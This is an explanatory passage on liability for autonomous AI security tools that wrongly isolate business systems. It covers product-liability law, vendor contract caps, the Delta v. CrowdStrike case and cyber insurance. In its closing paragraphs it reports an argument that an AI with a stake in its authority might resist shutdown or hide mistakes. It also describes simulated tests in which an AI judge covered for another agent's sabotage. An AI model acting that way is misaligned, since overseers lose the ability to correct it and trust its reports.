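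The directive doesn't help with the billing server, because only natural persons (human beings) can claim, along with anyone who takes over their claim, such as an insurer. It covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover a company's lost sales. Employees whose wages arrive a day late can't claim either, because their loss is purely financial.

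The result could be different on a hospital ward. If a product isolates the only medication terminal and a patient receives a dose that causes an allergic reaction, the directive covers the patient's injury. The vendor couldn't limit this claim through its contract with the hospital. It also couldn't pay the patient less because the hospital had forgotten to exclude the terminal, though it could seek a contribution from the hospital afterwards. The patient would still have to show a defect, and the vendor's best defence might be that it had clearly warned hospitals to exclude such machines.

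Under the directive, a manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that appeared after the sale, but this defence fails if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control. An update that substantially changes an older product can also bring that product under the new rules. If a hospital bought its security software in 2025, the vendor's liability to patients might therefore have grown by 2027, even without a new contract.

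### Negligence and purely financial loss

Someone claiming negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person or company, and so caused the harm. Records of testing, approvals and override drills would be important evidence. If the vendor never tested its detector on a server migration, the deploying company could argue that any competent vendor would have done so.

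Many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. In the US state of Georgia, the "economic loss rule" generally bars such claims when the loss arises from a contract (TechRadar, *Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to go ahead after okay from Judge*). The rule is meant to stop companies that negotiated a price and a limit on liability from escaping that bargain by suing for negligence instead of breach of contract.

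The rule makes sense between two large companies with lawyers. It is harder to defend when applied to employees who are paid late, because they made no agreement with the vendor. In practice, they would turn to their employer, which promised to pay them on a certain day.

### What the vendor's contract promises

For most companies, the contract is the best hope of recovering anything. CrowdStrike describes its usual terms in its report to investors for the quarter to 30 April 2026. Here is how they might apply to a wrong isolation:

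| Term | What CrowdStrike typically offers | Would it cover a wrong isolation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance warranty (a promise about how the product works) | Consistent with applicable industry standards, and materially in line with its online documentation | Only if the isolation contradicts the documentation or falls below the standards |
| Breach warranty | For customers of its managed service, certain costs of a cybersecurity breach, subject to conditions | No, because there was no breach |
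| Indemnity (a promise to cover the cost of someone else's claim) | Claims that the product infringes another party's intellectual property | No, even if the company's own clients sue over late invoices |

CrowdStrike adds that it has sometimes agreed to other warranties and indemnities, so a large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

The performance warranty depends on what the vendor promises in the documentation. If the vendor promises that the product never isolates an excluded server, and the product isolates one anyway, the company has a good claim. If the documentation only describes how the product isolates machines that look infected, a mistaken isolation may still match that description. The company should therefore look for specific promises about exclusions and caps before it considers the general wording.

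The breach warranty gives the vendor a small financial reason to isolate systems too readily, because the vendor pays something when it misses an attack but nothing when it wrongly stops a business. CrowdStrike insures this warranty, which weakens the incentive, and a vendor that caused too many outages would lose customers. Still, a warranty that covered both kinds of mistake would be better balanced.

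AI contracts may offer even less. According to a widely repeated claim, only 17% of them warrant that the product will match its documentation, against 42% of ordinary software contracts. The figures come from Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article on Stanford Law School's website that compares AI contracts with software-as-a-service contracts, using data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. TermScout's *Contract Clause Database* records whether the vendor in each contract warrants that its services "will comply with documentation or specifications", so the claim reports the comparison correctly.

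The evidence behind it is thin, however. Mack describes the contracts as a sampling but doesn't say how many there were, which vendors wrote them or how many came from security companies. If the sample contained only 30 AI contracts, 17% would be five of them, and finding the warranty in three more of the 30 would have raised the figure to 27%. The 42% also means most ordinary software contracts in the data lacked the warranty. A customer should read its own contract instead of assuming the average applies. The same article also gives 17% for a separate finding, the share of AI contracts in which the vendor commits to complying with all applicable laws.

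Mack also found that 88% of the AI contracts limited the vendor's liability, compared with 81% of ordinary ones. Such caps are therefore common in both. The size of the cap and the losses the contract excludes matter more than whether a cap exists.

Suppose the invented company pays $60,000 a year for its security product. The contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees and excludes lost profits. The outage cost the company $400,000, of which $50,000 was for overtime and restarting systems and $350,000 was lost profit. Even if the vendor clearly broke a promise, the company could recover only the $50,000. Without the exclusion, the cap would still limit recovery to $60,000, or 15% of the loss.

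Vendors can promise that a product will respect a cap or an exclusion, because ordinary software can enforce those whatever the model's output. They argue that AI is probabilistic, so they can't guarantee what it will do. This is a fair reason to refuse a promise that the product will never isolate the wrong laptop, but it doesn't justify refusing to guarantee caps and exclusions. For accuracy, Mack suggests tying a warranty to performance measures, with remedies such as retraining the model or crediting part of the fee. For example, a vendor could promise that at least 90% of isolations over a quarter will be correct. A credit of a few thousand dollars wouldn't pay for the billing server, but the vendor would have to measure its error rate to offer one.

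### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The best-known test of such terms is the dispute over security vendor CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024. It involves a very large business loss and a change to the customer's computers that the customer says it never approved.

Delta Air Lines cancelled an estimated 7,000 flights in five days, affecting more than a million customers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). In October 2024, Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia over the outage. CRN's *CrowdStrike Seeks Dismissal For Most Of Delta Lawsuit Claims* reports that Delta claimed over $500 million in out-of-pocket losses and that CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss eight of Delta's nine claims.

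The two companies disagree on three main points:

- **The limit on liability.** The contract includes a clause limiting CrowdStrike's liability and a cap on damages, as NBC Philadelphia reports. CrowdStrike argued that Delta was trying to get around both, and that the economic loss rule prevented it from doing so. Delta alleged gross negligence, a much more serious failure than ordinary carelessness. Courts often refuse to enforce a cap against gross negligence, so this claim could be worth far more than a claim for breach of contract.
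- **Permission for the update.** According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta says CrowdStrike installed the update "without its knowledge or consent". CrowdStrike replied that the subscription agreement authorised it to access and update Delta's systems, as the aviation news service ch-aviation relates.
- **Delta's slow recovery.** CrowdStrike blames Delta's own decisions for the length of the disruption. United Airlines cancelled about 1,500 flights, roughly a fifth of Delta's total. The airlines differ in more than their preparation, so the comparison doesn't prove CrowdStrike's point, but it does suggest that not all of Delta's loss followed inevitably from the update.

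In May 2025, a judge let part of Delta's case against CrowdStrike continue. Delta could pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, along with a narrowed claim that CrowdStrike had fraudulently promised not to introduce an "unauthorized back door", according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The judge cited Delta's allegation that testing CrowdStrike's update on a single computer would have revealed the error.

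Press accounts differ on how much of its case Delta lost in that ruling. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge rejected the most serious allegations, including fraud, product liability and deceptive practices. It adds that Georgia judges can dismiss a claim at this stage only if they are certain it could not succeed. The judge therefore allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence and trespass without deciding whether either happened.

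The case was still undecided in 2026, and no court has yet ruled on whether the cap holds. CrowdStrike reported that discovery, in which the two sides exchange evidence, was continuing, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in June that the companies were suing each other. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects to defeat the claim or have damages limited to "single-digit millions of dollars". An award of $9 million would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost.

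The trespass claim may matter most for autonomous response, because isolating a machine changes the customer's system. The vendor would normally have permission to do this, since the customer bought the product for that purpose. But if the customer had excluded its billing server and the product isolated it anyway, the customer could argue that the vendor had no permission to do so. The claim might fail in Georgia, where computer trespass requires a person to know that the use is unauthorised. A vendor whose software ignored an exclusion by mistake could say it didn't know. A contract that makes the customer's exclusions a limit on the vendor's permission would at least settle what the vendor had agreed to.

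Passengers whose travel was disrupted have had less success against CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that a federal court had dismissed their lawsuit in June 2025 because a federal airline deregulation law blocks state-law claims related to airline services. An appeal court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026) reports that a passenger has since asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. The deregulation law is specific to airlines, so it wouldn't protect a vendor whose product had stopped a payroll.

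The US Department of Transportation investigated how Delta had treated its passengers. It closed the case without a penalty in November 2025 but this wasn't made public until the following June, according to The Straits Times' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike*. Delta had to answer for refunds and baggage even though the faulty update came from its supplier. The result would be much the same under NIS2 or DORA.

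According to its filings, including *Commitments and Contingencies*, CrowdStrike also incurred about $196 million in expenses related to the incident between the outage and April 2026, after insurance. That figure excludes the cost of the special packages it offered to keep customers. It is about 14% of the company's revenue for one quarter, and well under half of what one customer says it lost.

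### Who pays if the vendor doesn't?

A company that can't recover its loss from the vendor may be able to claim on its own cyber insurance. It should check whether the policy covers system failures or only attacks, because a mistaken isolation may involve no attacker. It should also check for a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours, before the insurer covers lost income.

Suppose the company in the invented case has a policy that covers lost profit after the first 12 hours, with a $25,000 deductible. If the $350,000 loss built up evenly over the day, the insurer would count half of it, $175,000, and pay $150,000 after the deductible. With $50,000 from the vendor, the company would still bear $200,000. If the isolation had lasted only ten hours, the insurer would pay nothing.

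Insurers also dispute large claims. United's insurer told a federal court that it owed nothing for the CrowdStrike outage because other parties had already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. Southwest Airlines claimed on its cyber policies after a system failure in 2016. One insurer had agreed to pay up to $10 million for losses above $50 million, but argued that the covered losses never reached that threshold. In January 2026, a court sided with Southwest on which losses counted, the law firm Crowell & Moring reports. The ruling came nearly ten years after the failure, a delay that a small company might not survive.

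After paying a claim, an insurer can often pursue whoever caused the loss. In February 2026, Delaware's highest court let insurers proceed with contract claims against the software company Blackbaud over its customers' losses from a ransomware attack (Gross, 2026, *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery*). Such claims could put pressure on vendors in a way that a single small customer couldn't. But an insurer that takes over a customer's claim is normally bound by the same limits, so a $60,000 cap would still apply to each customer's loss.

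### Should liability follow control?

A common proposal is that whoever controls a risk should pay for the harm it causes. The vendor controls the detector, the default settings and the updates, so it would pay when a faulty detector mistakes a payroll run for ransomware. The deploying organisation controls the permissions and asset labels, so it would pay when the system isolates a server that the organisation forgot to label. Each party would then have a reason to reduce the risks it controls.

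Present contracts often fail to give the vendor that reason. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers like the invented company, and each year its product wrongly isolates ten billing servers across all of them, costing the customers $4 million in total. If the vendor's liability is capped at $50,000 per outage, it pays at most $500,000. Better testing that prevented all ten outages for $1 million a year would save the customers much more than it cost, but the vendor would lose money on it if liability were its only concern.

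Vendors do have other concerns, including their reputation, but it is uncertain how much reputation restrains them. CrowdStrike kept growing after an outage that grounded flights around the world. Its revenue in the quarter to April 2026 was 26% higher than a year earlier, though it might have grown faster without the outage.

The main difficulty with the proposal is that control is often shared, as with the disconnected change calendar. The vendor may also hold the only records that show who was at fault. If the vendor were fully liable, a company would recover its whole $400,000 and so have little reason to spend an afternoon labelling its servers. A small vendor that faced a $400,000 claim from each of 1,000 customers on the same day might also go bankrupt, leaving them with nothing.

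Supporters of the proposal can answer that the vendor and the customer share control, so they should share liability instead of leaving nearly all of it with the customer. Courts already divide responsibility between several careless parties. A contract could set a higher cap for failures that only the vendor can prevent, such as ignoring an exclusion, and keep the ordinary cap for mistakes to which the customer contributed. The vendor could also bear the burden of proof if it failed to keep the relevant records. Customers would pay some of the added cost through higher prices, but they already pay for the outages.

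A more basic objection is that liability comes too late. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that an organisation can be liable without the AI being deterred when it acts. A human analyst about to isolate a billing server knows they could lose their job over a bad decision, and may stop to check the calendar. An AI system has no career or professional standing to protect, so it won't hesitate because a court might make the vendor pay years later.

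One response would be to give the system something to lose. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, thinks this could backfire, because a system that wanted to keep its authority might resist shutdown or hide its mistakes. A security agent that hid wrongful isolations would be worse than one that made them openly.

Liability acts on the people who set up the system. They decide beforehand which servers the agent can reach, and they can be made to care about the cost of a mistake. DeBardeleben accepts this in part, but insists that an organisation must turn its responsibility into controls, such as narrow permissions and tested rollback, before the agent acts. An insurer could encourage such controls by charging less to a company that has put its billing server off limits to the agent or tested its rollback.

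But liability is a poor guide to which controls will work. A company that fears a lawsuit might add a second AI model to approve the first one's isolations, because that looks careful. DeBardeleben describes simulated tests at Anthropic in which an AI judge declined to report another agent's sabotage because it shared that agent's objection to the task. If both models misread a server migration in the same way, the second would approve the first one's mistaken isolation, and the company would still be without its invoices.
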